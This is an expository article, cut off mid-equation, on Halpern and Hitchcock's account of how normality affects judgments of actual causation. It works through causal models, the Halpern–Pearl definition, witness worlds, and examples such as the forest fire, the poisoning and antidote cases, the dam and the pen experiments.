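# Normality in actual causation: the Halpern–Hitchcock account and its formalisations

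## Causal models, actual causes and why equations are not enough

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other. "Lightning caused last night's forest fire" is a claim about actual causation, whereas "lightning causes forest fires" is a general law that would remain true even if a cigarette had started last night's fire. Courts must establish actual causation to decide who is responsible for a harm, and computer programs that diagnose faults must identify it to explain what went wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of it in hundreds of papers, and nearly all of these definitions have faced counterexamples.

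Normality was introduced to repair one family of these definitions. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher at Caltech, hold that whether one event caused another depends partly on how the second depended on the first and partly on what is normal, in the sense of usual, expected or as it should be. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2018) adds normality to an existing definition that uses only dependence. That definition works surprisingly well, and the cases where it fails are quite specific.

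### Equations for a forest fire

Causal modelling began in the 1920s, largely with the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. The framework used here is that of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In this framework, a causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix the values of some of them.

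Take a forest that burned on a night when lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a lit match. Three variables describe the night: L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, ML is 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if not. The equation for F depends on the wood. If it is dry enough for either spark to start the fire, the equation is

F = max(L, ML),

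so that F is 1 as soon as one of the two is 1. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is

F = min(L, ML).

The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in computer code, and never the reverse. If somebody starts the fire with a blowtorch, F becomes 1, but it does not follow that lightning struck or that the arsonist dropped anything.

The model has an equation for each of its endogenous variables, L, ML and F. The factors behind the lightning and the arsonist's decision go into an exogenous variable U, whose value is set outside the model. U can be a pair (i, j), where i settles whether the weather produces lightning and j whether the arsonist is inclined to drop the match, so the first two equations are L = i and ML = j. A setting of the exogenous variables is a context. If the model is acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself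 through others, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, which can be found by solving the equations in order from the earliest variable to the last. In the context (1, 1), both sparks occur and the forest burns under either equation for F.

Up to this point the model only describes what happened. It earns its keep through interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside: one deletes its equation, writes in the chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. The notation [ML ← 0](F = 1) means that F would be 1 if something set ML to 0, and

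(M, u) ⊨ [ML ← 0](F = 1)

means that this holds in model M and context u. In the context (1, 1) the formula is true of the dry forest, because the lightning is enough, and false of the wet one. In the dry forest it takes a double intervention, [L ← 0, ML ← 0], to bring F down to 0.

A world is an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable, so three two-valued variables give eight worlds. These include L = 1, ML = 1, F = 0, where both sparks land in dry wood and nothing burns. This assignment violates the equation for F, but it still counts as a world, and an intervention on F would produce it.

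Defining causation with a model that already contains causal information can look circular. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, reply that the equations describe what would happen under every intervention, but not what did happen. From F = max(L, ML) alone, nobody could learn whether a fire occurred, let alone what started it. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the modeller chooses the variables, but once they are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle one can check them by intervening.

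### Where "without A, no B" fails

The obvious way to get a verdict from such a model is to ask whether the effect would have occurred without the candidate cause. David Hume suggested this test in 1748, David Lewis built the best-known modern theory around it in 1973, and courts apply it to injury claims as the but-for test. In the notation above, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and some other value x′ gives (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where ¬φ means that φ is false.

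In the wet forest, the lightning and the match both pass the test and count as causes, because removing either one prevents the fire. In the dry forest the test fails. Either one would have burned the forest without the other, so neither passes and the fire is left without a cause. The disjunction "lightning or match" does pass, since there would have been no fire without at least one of them, but Halpern and Pearl, whose definition comes next, do not allow disjunctive causes. They argue that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did.

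Backup causes create a different problem for the but-for test. In an example from Hitchcock (2007), *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had held back, a backup would have poisoned the coffee instead. Hardly anyone doubts that the assassin's poisoning caused the death, but by the but-for test it did not, because the victim would have died without it. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. It is harder to handle than the fire, because a good definition has to count the assassin as a cause of the death but not the backup, who only stood ready.

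### The 2005 definition, clause by clause

Halpern and Pearl (2008; journal version 2005) deal with both failures in *Causes and Explanations* by requiring dependence under a contingency. Even if the effect does not depend on the cause in the actual circumstances, it may do so when certain other variables take suitable values. For example, the fire does not depend on the lightning when the arsonist drops a match, but it would if he did not drop one.

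The danger is that with enough freedom to rearrange the circumstances one can make almost anything depend on almost anything, so most of the definition consists of limits on that freedom. X may be one variable or several, and X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold:

- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the candidate cause and the effect actually happened.
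- AC2. One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find a value x′ for X and values w for W such that, if z* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z, both of these hold:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. With W set to w, changing X from x to x′ removes the effect.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. With X back at its actual value, the effect occurs, even if only some of the variables in W take their values from w, and even if one puts any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.
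- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Z contains the variables along the route from cause to effect, and W contains all the others. AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that the variables in W may be adjusted. If W is empty, nothing is adjusted, so every single-variable but-for cause is also a cause on this definition. AC2(b) requires the effect to still occur under the adjustments when X keeps its actual value, so that the adjustments can reveal the influence of X but can't change the effect by themselves. When w consists of the actual values of the variables in W, AC2(b) holds automatically, because restoring X then restores everything that actually happened. Halpern's simpler 2015 definition allows only this case.

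The requirement that AC2(b) hold for every subset of W was added later to deal with a case that Hopkins and Pearl had found. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second does not shoot. A third man loads his own gun and shoots, and the prisoner dies. If W contains the second and third men, and we set them so that the second shoots and the third does not, the prisoner dies if the first man loads the gun and lives if he does not, so AC2(a) holds. If AC2(b) covered only the full setting of W, it would hold too, and loading a gun that nobody fired would count as a cause of death. But AC2(b) also covers the subset that contains only the third man. If we set only him not to shoot, the second man does not shoot either, as in the actual case, and the prisoner lives although the gun is loaded, so AC2(b) correctly fails.

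AC3 excludes irrelevant conjuncts from causes. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match does. For years the clause also appeared to guarantee that a cause is always a single variable's value. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) shows that the 2005 version of the definition does not guarantee this. In the counterexample, two scanners record one person's vote. A second voter's support is enough on its own to elect the candidate, and had she not supported the candidate, she would have set both scanners to zero. The two scanner readings together are a cause of the win, but neither is a cause alone. Such cases are rare, and in the standard examples from philosophy and law, causes are single events.

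### The definition at work

In the dry forest with context (1, 1), the candidate cause is the lightning, L = 1. AC1 holds because lightning struck and the forest burned, and AC3 holds because the candidate is a single conjunct. For AC2, we put L and F in Z and the match variable ML in W, and set ML to 0. Setting L to 0 as well gives F = 0, which satisfies AC2(a). Setting L back to 1 gives F = 1 whether ML is 0 or 1, which satisfies AC2(b). So the lightning is a cause of the fire, and the same argument with L and ML exchanged shows that the match is too.

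The argument depends on the world L = 0, ML = 0, F = 0, in which there is no lightning, no match and no fire. Halpern calls the settings of X and W that satisfy AC2 "witnesses", and the word applies equally well to the world those settings produce. A witness in this sense is a world, reached by intervention, that lacks both the candidate cause and the effect and shows that the candidate caused the effect. In the wet forest, the witness for the lightning is L = 0, ML = 1, F = 0, where the match still drops and W keeps its actual value.

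For the assassin, Halpern and Hitchcock use four variables. A is 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, R is 1 if the backup is ready to do so, B is 1 if the backup actually does, and D is 1 if the victim dies. The context fixes A and R, and the other two equations are

B = (1 − A) × R
D = max(A, B).

The backup acts only if she is ready and the assassin has not acted. Either dose kills. In the actual context, A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1.

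The but-for test fails here because if A is set to 0 and the rest follows the equations, B becomes 1 and the victim still dies. But if R and B are put in W and held at their actual values, 1 and 0, the victim lives when A is 0. AC2(a) therefore holds, and AC2(b) holds automatically because the variables in W have their actual values. The assassin's poisoning is a cause of the death. The witness is the world A = 0, R = 1, B = 0, D = 0, in which the backup is ready, sees that the assassin has done nothing, and does nothing herself. This world violates the equation for B, which the definition permits. Another witness, with R set to 0, satisfies that equation because the backup was never ready, so nobody poisons the drink.

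The backup's readiness, R = 1, does not count as a cause of the death. While A is 1 the victim dies whatever R is, so R can satisfy AC2(a) only if A is put in W and set to 0. The death then depends on readiness, because a ready backup poisons the drink and an unready one does not. But R fails AC2(b), which requires that the victim still die when any variables on the route from R to D are returned to their actual values. The backup's poisoning, B, never took place, so its actual value is 0, and with A at 0, R at 1 and B at 0 the victim lives. Moving B into W does not help, because R influences D only through B.

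The verdict depends heavily on the variable B. Without it, the equation for death becomes D = max(A, R), which has the same form as the dry forest example, and the backup's readiness is as much a cause as the assassin's poison. Halpern and Hitchcock say more generally that, to show that one event preempted another, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. A lawyer relies on such a variable when she uses evidence of which side the bullet entered to argue that one gunman, and not the other, killed the victim.

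### Same equations, different verdicts

The problem that led to normality appears in another poisoning example, which Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Halpern and Hitchcock expect most people to say that the antidote did not cause the survival, since there was no poison to neutralise.

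To write the case as a model, let A be 1 if the assassin does not poison the coffee (the reverse of the coding in the previous story), let B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and let VS be 1 if the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote:

VS = max(A, B).

This is the equation for the dry forest, with the assassin's restraint replacing the lightning, the antidote replacing the match and survival replacing the fire. The actual values are also all 1, so the proof that the match was a cause also shows that the antidote was a cause. The witness is the world A = 0, B = 0, VS = 0, in which the assassin poisons the coffee, the bodyguard does nothing and the victim dies.

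Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, and it applies well beyond the 2005 definition. If two models have the same equations and the same actual values, any definition based only on these must treat them alike. To hold that the match caused the fire but the antidote did not cause the survival, one must either use different variables in one of the models or base the definition on something more than equations and actual values.

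In another of Hitchcock's stories, a bodyguard puts a harmless antidote in the victim's coffee. His friend, who wants him to look good and win a promotion, then adds a poison that the antidote neutralises. The friend would not have added the poison without the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. If A = 1 means that the antidote goes in and P = 1 means that the poison stays out, then P = 1 − A, and the victim survives if max(A, P) = 1. Apart from the letters, these are the equations for preemption by an assassin whose backup is certain to be ready. The definition therefore makes the antidote a cause of survival, because the victim would die if the antidote were removed while the poison was held fixed. Intuition is less firm here than in the first antidote case. Hitchcock reports that many people deny that this antidote caused the survival, some affirm it and many have no clear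 view. The argument that equations are not enough therefore relies mainly on the first case.

The second problem is disagreement about a single case. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Everyone can agree that watering would have saved the flowers, and on the equation, in which they die if the weather is hot and dry and nobody waters them. This equation has the same form as the one for the wet forest, including the min, and on the 2005 definition the weather and the neighbour's failure to act are both causes. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's failure to act. Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes, and others give them a secondary status.

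If two people accept the same equations but disagree about what caused an event, a theory built from the equations alone implies that one of them is mistaken. Many philosophers would accept this, because they think causation can be analysed much as a chemist analyses a molecule, and some analyses are wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock respond by citing experiments in which people's moral beliefs affect their causal judgments although the equations are not in dispute. These experiments support a claim about judgment, but the argument needs a further premise to show that the relation being judged varies too. Hitchcock holds that objectivity matters for the equations, and that verdicts on particular causes can be partly pragmatic because they serve mainly to assign responsibility afterwards. Some disagreements can also be explained without normality. When a traffic engineer blames a crash on the road,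 an educator on poor driving lessons and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up, each may be using a model with different variables.

Halpern and Pearl had seen part of the problem. At the end of their 2005 paper, they let the modeller specify which settings of the variables are allowable and restrict AC2 to those. In their example, a plant dies because Billy, who had promised to water it, did not. Vladimir Putin did not water it either, but he does not count as a cause if the modeller disallows the setting in which he waters it.

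A fixed list cannot work in general, as Halpern's hospital example shows. Billy is ill, doctor 1 is assigned to him and forgets to treat him, and any of 99 other doctors could have stepped in. Keeping doctor 2's inaction from counting as a cause would require ruling out the setting in which doctor 2 treats Billy. But if doctor 2 is assigned instead and forgets, that same setting is needed to count his inaction as a cause. Whether an alternative is too far-fetched to consider depends on what actually happened, so the test has to compare the alternative with the actual world.

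Several writers had by then proposed building such a contrast into the theory. Hitchcock, Hall in *Structural equations and causation* (2007), and Peter Menzies in work from 2004 onwards distinguished default or normal conditions from departures from them. In 2008 Halpern ranked whole worlds by how normal they are. Halpern and Hitchcock developed this ranking into a general account, in which a world where the assassin poisons the coffee can no longer serve as a witness for the antidote as a cause, because it is less normal than the world where he changed his mind.

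## The rule that a witness must be at least as normal as the actual world

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations of a causal model unchanged and add an ordering of worlds. An extended causal model is a triple (S, F, ⪰), where S lists the variables and their possible values, F contains the equations, and ⪰ is the normality order. The notation s ⪰ s′ means that the world s is at least as normal as the world s′.

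The order is reflexive (every world is at least as normal as itself) and transitive (if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″). If s ⪰ s′ but not s′ ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal than s′, written s ≻ s′. If both hold, the worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ s′. The order need not be total, so two worlds may be incomparable, with neither s ⪰ s′ nor s′ ⪰ s.

Calling two worlds equally normal ranks them as tied, whereas calling them incomparable leaves them unranked relative to each other. For example, a modeller may see no way to rank the world in which lightning alone burns the forest against the world in which the arsonist alone does, because lightning is rare, arson is a crime, and rarity is hard to weigh against wrongdoing. In 2008 Halpern did not allow for incomparable worlds. He gave each world a rank, either a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity, with higher ranks for less normal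 worlds, and any two ranks can be compared.

The 2018 text of *Graded Causation and Defaults* defines these worlds as assignments of values to the "exogenous" variables, but this should be "endogenous". According to a footnote there, the relevant worlds all come from intervening on endogenous variables while the exogenous ones stay fixed, and the companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013), has the right word. Taken literally, the 2018 definition would make the normality order useless, because all the worlds that interventions can reach from one context would count as the same world. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2018) includes both kinds of variable in a world. This doesn't affect the comparisons, since the worlds being compared have the same exogenous values.

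### The added clause

AC2(a) asks whether the effect disappears when X takes the value x′ and the variables in W take the values w. Halpern and Hitchcock add a condition on the world in which it disappears:

- AC2(a), with normality: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, and s(X ← x′, W ← w, u) ⪰ s(u).

Here s(u) is the actual world, which context u produces without any intervention. The world on the left of ⪰ results from setting X to x′ and W to w in the same context and letting the equations determine the remaining variables. The other conditions are unchanged. The new test applies only to the world in which the effect is absent, so the altered worlds in AC2(b) can be arbitrarily abnormal. A witness that passes the test is called admissible.

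The 2008 version of the clause was looser. Halpern required only that some world where X = x′ and W = w be at least as normal as the actual one, and the effect might still occur in that world. The later clause requires the witness itself to be at least as normal as the actual world.

The rule excludes witnesses that are less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it, because ⪰ does not hold in either case. It allows equally normal witnesses. Halpern considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but decided against it because of how it would handle elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters should count as a cause of the win. But if all ways of voting are equally normal, the world in which one supporter switches sides is only as normal as the actual one, so under the strict rule the win would have no cause.

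The election also shows that ranking worlds as equally normal can give a different verdict from leaving them unranked. If a modeller leaves the voting patterns unranked because there seems to be no basis for calling any vote the normal one, the patterns are incomparable. Every witness then fails the rule, and again nobody's vote counts as a cause of the win. To get the sensible verdict, the modeller has to state that the patterns are equally normal.

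*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which generalises the definition, suggests counting something as a cause only if the alternative setting is "not abnormal". This is harmless as a gloss, but it omits the comparison with what actually happened. In the wet forest, where the fire took both lightning and a match, the witness for the match is a night with lightning and no arsonist. Such a night is unusual, so a test that rejected all abnormal worlds might reject it. It passes the comparative test because it is still more normal than a night with lightning and an arsonist.

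The rule makes AC2 harder to satisfy, so it can only remove single events as causes, but it can add conjunctions. Suppose a vault opens only if two officers both turn their keys, and the officers always act together, so that a world where only one turns a key is less normal than a world where both do or neither does. Neither officer's turn now counts as a cause by itself. Removing one turn alone leads to an abnormal world, and leaving the other key unturned as well violates AC2(b), because the first officer's key does not open the vault alone. The two turns together do have an admissible witness, the world where neither officer turns a key. The conjunction is therefore a cause, and it now satisfies AC3 because neither turn satisfies AC2 on its own.

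### Exceptional and routine

The clause has a psychological motivation. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they are more likely to change something exceptional that led to it than something routine. Halpern illustrates this with a commuter who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he arrives at 6:10. People usually blame the traffic rather than his leaving at 5:30, although he might have been on time if he had left at 5:20.

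The traffic and the departure time are both but-for causes of his lateness if changing either one alone would have made him on time. A world with ordinary traffic and a 5:30 departure is more normal than the actual world, so the traffic has an admissible witness. A world with bad traffic and a 5:20 departure is less normal than the actual world, so the departure time has no admissible witness.

Halpern calls the clause a formalisation of Kahneman and Miller's observation, but it is much stricter. Kahneman and Miller described what people are more likely to do. The commuter may well think "if only I had left earlier". A rule that allowed for this would make his departure a weaker cause, whereas this clause rules it out as a cause.

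### The match and the oxygen

The rule requires an order on worlds. Halpern and Hitchcock use a rough guideline to derive one from the typical values of variables. One world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none take less typical values. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them. Variables that obey their equations count as behaving typically unless there is reason to think otherwise.

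Someone lights a match and a fire starts. Let ML be 1 if someone lights the match, O be 1 if oxygen is present and F be 1 if there is a fire. The equation is

F = min(ML, O),

which is the equation of the wet forest, and all three variables are actually 1. On the 2005 definition the match and the oxygen are both causes, because there would have been no fire without either. Yet most people call the match the cause and the oxygen a background condition.

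In an ordinary room, a lit match is atypical and oxygen is typical. The witness for the match is the world ML = 0, O = 1, F = 0. ML has a more typical value there than in the actual world, and no variable has a less typical one, since F obeys its equation in both. The witness is therefore more normal than the actual world, and the match is a cause. The witness for the oxygen is ML = 1, O = 0, F = 0, a room with a lit match and no oxygen. The only difference in typicality from the actual world is that O has a less typical value, so this witness is strictly less normal, and the oxygen is not a cause.

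If the fire occurs instead in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the equation and the actual values stay the same, but O = 0 becomes the typical value, so the oxygen now counts as a cause of the fire.

| World | What it is | Ordinary room | Chamber kept free of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML = 1, O = 1, F = 1 | actual world | | |
| ML = 0, O = 1, F = 0 | witness for the match | more normal, admissible | more normal, admissible |
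| ML = 1, O = 0, F = 0 | witness for the oxygen | less normal, excluded | more normal, admissible |

This agrees with what an investigator would say on finding that somebody had let air into the chamber. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might be the primary cause even in the chamber, because the match changes its state while the oxygen is merely present. They reply that one can accommodate this by treating the system's state at some starting time as its default. If the oxygen was already there at the start, its presence is normal, and the chamber gets the same normality order as the ordinary room.

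So the framework can give either verdict on the chamber, and the case is a weak test of the rule unless there are independent grounds for the normality order. Halpern and Hitchcock think such grounds exist. A lawyer who claims that a defendant did or did not cause a harm would have to argue for her view of what was normal, and others could criticise it.

The same comparison handles the hospital case, in which Billy's assigned doctor forgets to treat him and 99 other doctors could have done so. No fixed list of allowable settings could handle this case. Halpern gives rank 0 to the world where nobody is assigned to Billy and nobody treats him, and rank 1 to worlds where one doctor is assigned and treats him. Worlds where one doctor is assigned and nobody treats Billy have rank 2, and worlds where a doctor treats him although someone else was assigned have rank 3. The actual world has rank 2,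 so a witness must have rank 2 or lower. If doctor 1 is assigned, the world where he treats Billy has rank 1 and is admissible, while the world where doctor 2 treats Billy has rank 3 and is not. If doctor 2 is assigned and forgets, the world where he treats Billy has rank 1, and his inaction becomes the cause.

### The antidote nobody needed

In the case of the unneeded antidote, the only witness for the antidote fails the rule because it is incomparable in normality with the actual world. The assassin's restraint (A), the bodyguard's antidote (B) and the victim's survival (VS) all have the value 1 in the actual world and 0 in the witness.

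Halpern and Hitchcock assume that people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, so the typical values are A = 1 and B = 0. Only the assassin's behaviour is typical in the actual world, and only the bodyguard's is typical in the witness. VS obeys its equation in both worlds. Each world is more typical than the other on one variable, so the guideline makes them incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause of the survival.

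This result is harder to get with a total ranking. Halpern's sample ranking in 2008 gave rank 0 to worlds with neither substance in the coffee, rank 1 to worlds with either one and rank 2 to worlds with both. He concluded that the witness was less normal than the actual world, but both have rank 1, so the witness passes his test and the antidote is a cause. To exclude it, he would have had to rank the world with only the antidote as strictly more normal than the world with only the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock later wrote that such an ordering does not seem very natural, and they count being able to leave the two worlds unranked relative to each other as an advantage of their version. The ordering is not absurd, though, since poisoning people is a crime, unlike adding an antidote. A modeller who adopts it also avoids counting the antidote as a cause, because a strictly less normal witness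 fails the test, as an incomparable one does.

The verdict also depends on treating poisoning as atypical. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is not atypical for an assassin, since it is what assassins do. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that it is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. If we side with the readers and make A = 0 the typical value, both variables have more typical values in the witness than in the actual world, so the witness is admissible and the antidote counts as a cause. That seems wrong, because the antidote had no poison to neutralise, however regularly this assassin kills.

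The rule also excludes the assassin's restraint, A = 1, as a cause, because it has the same single witness as the antidote. On this account, then, nothing that anyone did in this story caused the victim to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock say that this does not strike them as especially counterintuitive, and they have a point, since the victim only drank harmless coffee. Still, "he survived because the assassin changed his mind" is a natural thing to say. In this model, no normality order can make that sentence true while denying that the antidote caused the survival, because both candidates depend on the same witness. Separating them takes a different model, for example one with a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

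### An order that leaves counterfactuals alone

Peter Menzies and, in a 2011 paper, the philosopher Franz Huber give normality a larger role, using it to help determine which counterfactuals are true. Philosophers often hold that a counterfactual such as "if the match had stayed dry, there would have been no fire" is true if there is no fire in the closest worlds where the match stays dry. Huber measures closeness with functions that rank worlds by how normal they are. If these functions give worse ranks to worlds that violate more of the equations, and also take account of how late the violations occur, they contain all the information about counterfactuals that the equations do. The theory then needs no separate equations, and it can also evaluate counterfactuals nested inside other counterfactuals.

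In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the equations alone determine what would have happened, and the normality order determines only which of the resulting worlds may serve as witnesses. The sentence "without oxygen there would have been no fire" is therefore true in both the ordinary room and the laboratory. People who disagree about what is normal can still agree on every counterfactual.

Halpern and Hitchcock admire Huber's result but give an example that a single order cannot handle. A department chair forbids faculty members to take pens from the office, and Professor Smith takes one anyway. The ban makes his taking a pen atypical, although it has no effect on what he does. A model needs to represent both that Smith would still take the pen under the ban and that doing so would violate a norm. A single order for counterfactuals and norms would have to rank the world where he takes the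 pen as closer to capture the first fact, but as less normal to capture the second. They also argue that keeping the two orders separate adds little complexity, because one can usually recover most of the normality order from the equations and a short list of typical values.

### Why typical events drop out

The rule has consequences beyond the oxygen example. Suppose a variable X has two possible values, the context fixes its value directly, and its typical value does not depend on any other variable in the model. If X has its typical value x, and the alternative x′ is less typical, then under the default guideline X = x has no admissible witness for any effect.

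Any witness must give X the value x′, because AC2(b) guarantees that the effect occurs when X is x and W is w. So X is less typical in every witness than in the actual world. The witness is therefore strictly less normal than the actual world, unless some other variable has a more typical value in the witness, in which case the two worlds are incomparable. Either way, the witness fails the requirement to be at least as normal as the actual world.

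This does not depend on the equations, so the result holds however strongly the effect depended on X. A driver's brakes work, as brakes usually do, and she stops before hitting a child. The child would have died if the brakes had failed, but under this rule the working brakes did not cause the child to live. Likewise, if the bodyguard in the poisoning story is off duty and the assassin relents, the assassin's restraint is not a cause of the victim's survival because restraint is typical, even though the victim would otherwise have died.

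The argument can fail for several reasons. If the alternative is as typical as what happened, as with votes, the witness may tie with the actual world. A variable with more than two values may have another alternative that is just as typical and also removes the effect. The guideline also allows special reasons for ranking worlds that would otherwise be incomparable. Suppose a permitted campfire, typical for the season, and an arsonist's match would each have burned the forest. The witness for the campfire has neither. It is less typical in lacking the campfire and more typical in lacking the arson, and a modeller who thinks arson is much the greater departure may rank it above the actual world. This last exception is unavailable when the effect simply depended on the event, as it did with the brakes. If nothing is held at a non-actual value, the remaining variables just follow their equations,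 so none becomes more typical and nothing offsets the loss of typicality.

Typicality can also depend on other variables. In the hospital example, if doctor 1 is assigned to Billy and treats him, the treatment is typical. The world in which he is assigned but doesn't treat Billy is less normal, so it cannot be a witness. Halpern nevertheless counts the treatment as a cause of the recovery. His witness is the world where nobody is assigned to Billy and nobody treats him, which has rank 0, while the actual world has rank 1. Because the treatment is typical only given the assignment, removing both gives a more normal world.

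### The dam that held

An anonymous referee worried that the account never lets a typical event count as a cause if its absence would have been atypical, and one proposed example puts that worry sharply. After abnormally heavy rain a dam holds, and the town below it stays dry. Let H be 1 if the rain is heavy, K be 1 if the dam holds and T be 1 if the town stays dry:

T = max(1 − H, K).

The town stays dry (T = 1) if the rain is ordinary (H = 0) or the dam holds (K = 1). In the actual world, the rain is heavy, the dam holds and the town stays dry, so all three variables are 1. If the dam had broken, the town would have flooded, so the dam's holding is a but-for cause. Its only witness is H = 1, K = 0, T = 0. Dams typically hold, so this world is strictly less normal than the actual one, and under the rule the dam did not cause the town to stay dry. This is a bad result, because the dam's purpose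 is to keep the town dry. The device that worked for the hospital does not help here, because with the rain set back to ordinary the town stays dry whether or not the dam holds.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply in a footnote that typicality can depend on the rain even if the dam's actual behaviour does not. This dam holds in any weather, but under heavy rain it would not be atypical for a dam to break. Like the pen example, this reply relies on keeping the normality order separate from the equations, so that the typical value of K can depend on H even though K itself does not.

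The reply succeeds only if, in such rain, a break is at least as typical as the dam holding. The witness is then at least as normal as the actual world, and the dam's holding is a cause. If the rain makes a break less surprising than usual but holding is still more typical, the witness remains strictly less normal than the actual world, and the dam's holding is still not a cause. The reply therefore works for a dam that was as likely as not to break, but not for one designed to withstand this much rain.

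Halpern and Hitchcock's own conception of normality adds to the difficulty because it includes norms of proper functioning, which describe how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work even if many do not work that way. A dam is supposed to hold in heavy rain. On that norm, holding is the typical value of K in any weather less severe than the dam was built to withstand, and the witness stays excluded even if the dam was badly maintained and most people expected it to fail. The reply works only if how often dams break in such rain counts for more than what dams are supposed to do.

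## Ranking causes by their most normal witness

The exclusion rule often leaves more than one cause, but a person explaining a fire usually names only one. Halpern and Hitchcock think people name the best cause, and they use the normality order again to determine which cause is best.

### Best witnesses

A cause can have several witnesses, because different settings of the variables in W may reveal the same dependence. A witness s is a best witness for X = x being a cause of φ if no other witness s′ for that cause is more normal, that is, if none satisfies s′ ≻ s. For example, when an assassin poisons the coffee while a backup stands ready, the poisoning has two witnesses as a cause of the death. The best is the world in which the backup was never ready, because people don't typically stand ready to commit murder and because this world, unlike the other, violates no equation.

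A cause is better the more normal its best witness is. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of its rivals. A candidate can therefore rank lower because a rival has a more normal witness, even if the candidate itself has not changed.

The account now uses normality both to exclude candidate causes and to grade those that remain. It excludes a candidate by comparing its witnesses with the actual world, then grades the remaining causes by comparing their most normal witnesses with one another. The second comparison does not involve the actual world.

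In the laboratory chamber that technicians keep free of oxygen, for example, neither the match nor the oxygen is excluded as a cause. To grade them, we compare a world with oxygen and no match to a world with a match and no oxygen. Each world contains one atypical thing, so the default guideline leaves the two incomparable. Neither is the better cause unless the modeller has a reason to treat a lit match as more or less atypical than an oxygen leak.

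The grades only rank causes, so they don't show how much better one cause is than another. Halpern also describes a numerical measure, the degree of responsibility, which he developed with the computer scientist Hana Chockler. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the effect depend on the candidate by the but-for test. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five votes must change before any one supporter becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each has a degree of 1. Normality affects this measure only through the exclusion rule, so a witness that barely passes counts as much as a very normal one. Two admissible but-for causes both have a degree of 1, so the measure cannot explain why people would prefer one of them.

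### Two people take the last pens

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, found such a preference in an experiment about a shortage of pens. They told participants about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, although the receptionist keeps e-mailing reminders of the rule. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left.

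Each participant rated one sentence, either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The mean rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Since each person rated only one sentence, the gap did not come from forcing a choice between the two.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and had each participant rate both sentences. Halpern and Hitchcock give the means as 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than in the original experiment, whose means convert to 6.2 and 2.8 on this scale. The professor's mean is practically neutral, so these participants did not, on average, agree that he caused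 the problem.

When taking a pen no longer broke a rule, the professor's mean rating fell by about a point to 3.0, and the assistant's rose by about a point to 3.53. The assistant did the same permitted thing in both versions, so Halpern and Hitchcock infer that people found the assistant more of a cause because the professor had become less of one. They conclude that causal judgment is partly comparative.

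The inference is weaker than it looks. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the changed story as one in which the professor may take pens, but Sytsma and colleagues say they removed the information about permission. If so, the assistant also lost an explicit permission, which alone might have raised the assistant's rating. Sytsma and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two ratings once the rule was removed.

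### What the account predicts about the assistant

Let PT be 1 if the professor takes a pen, AT be 1 if the assistant takes one, and PO be 1 if the receptionist has a problem. The equation is

PO = min(PT, AT),

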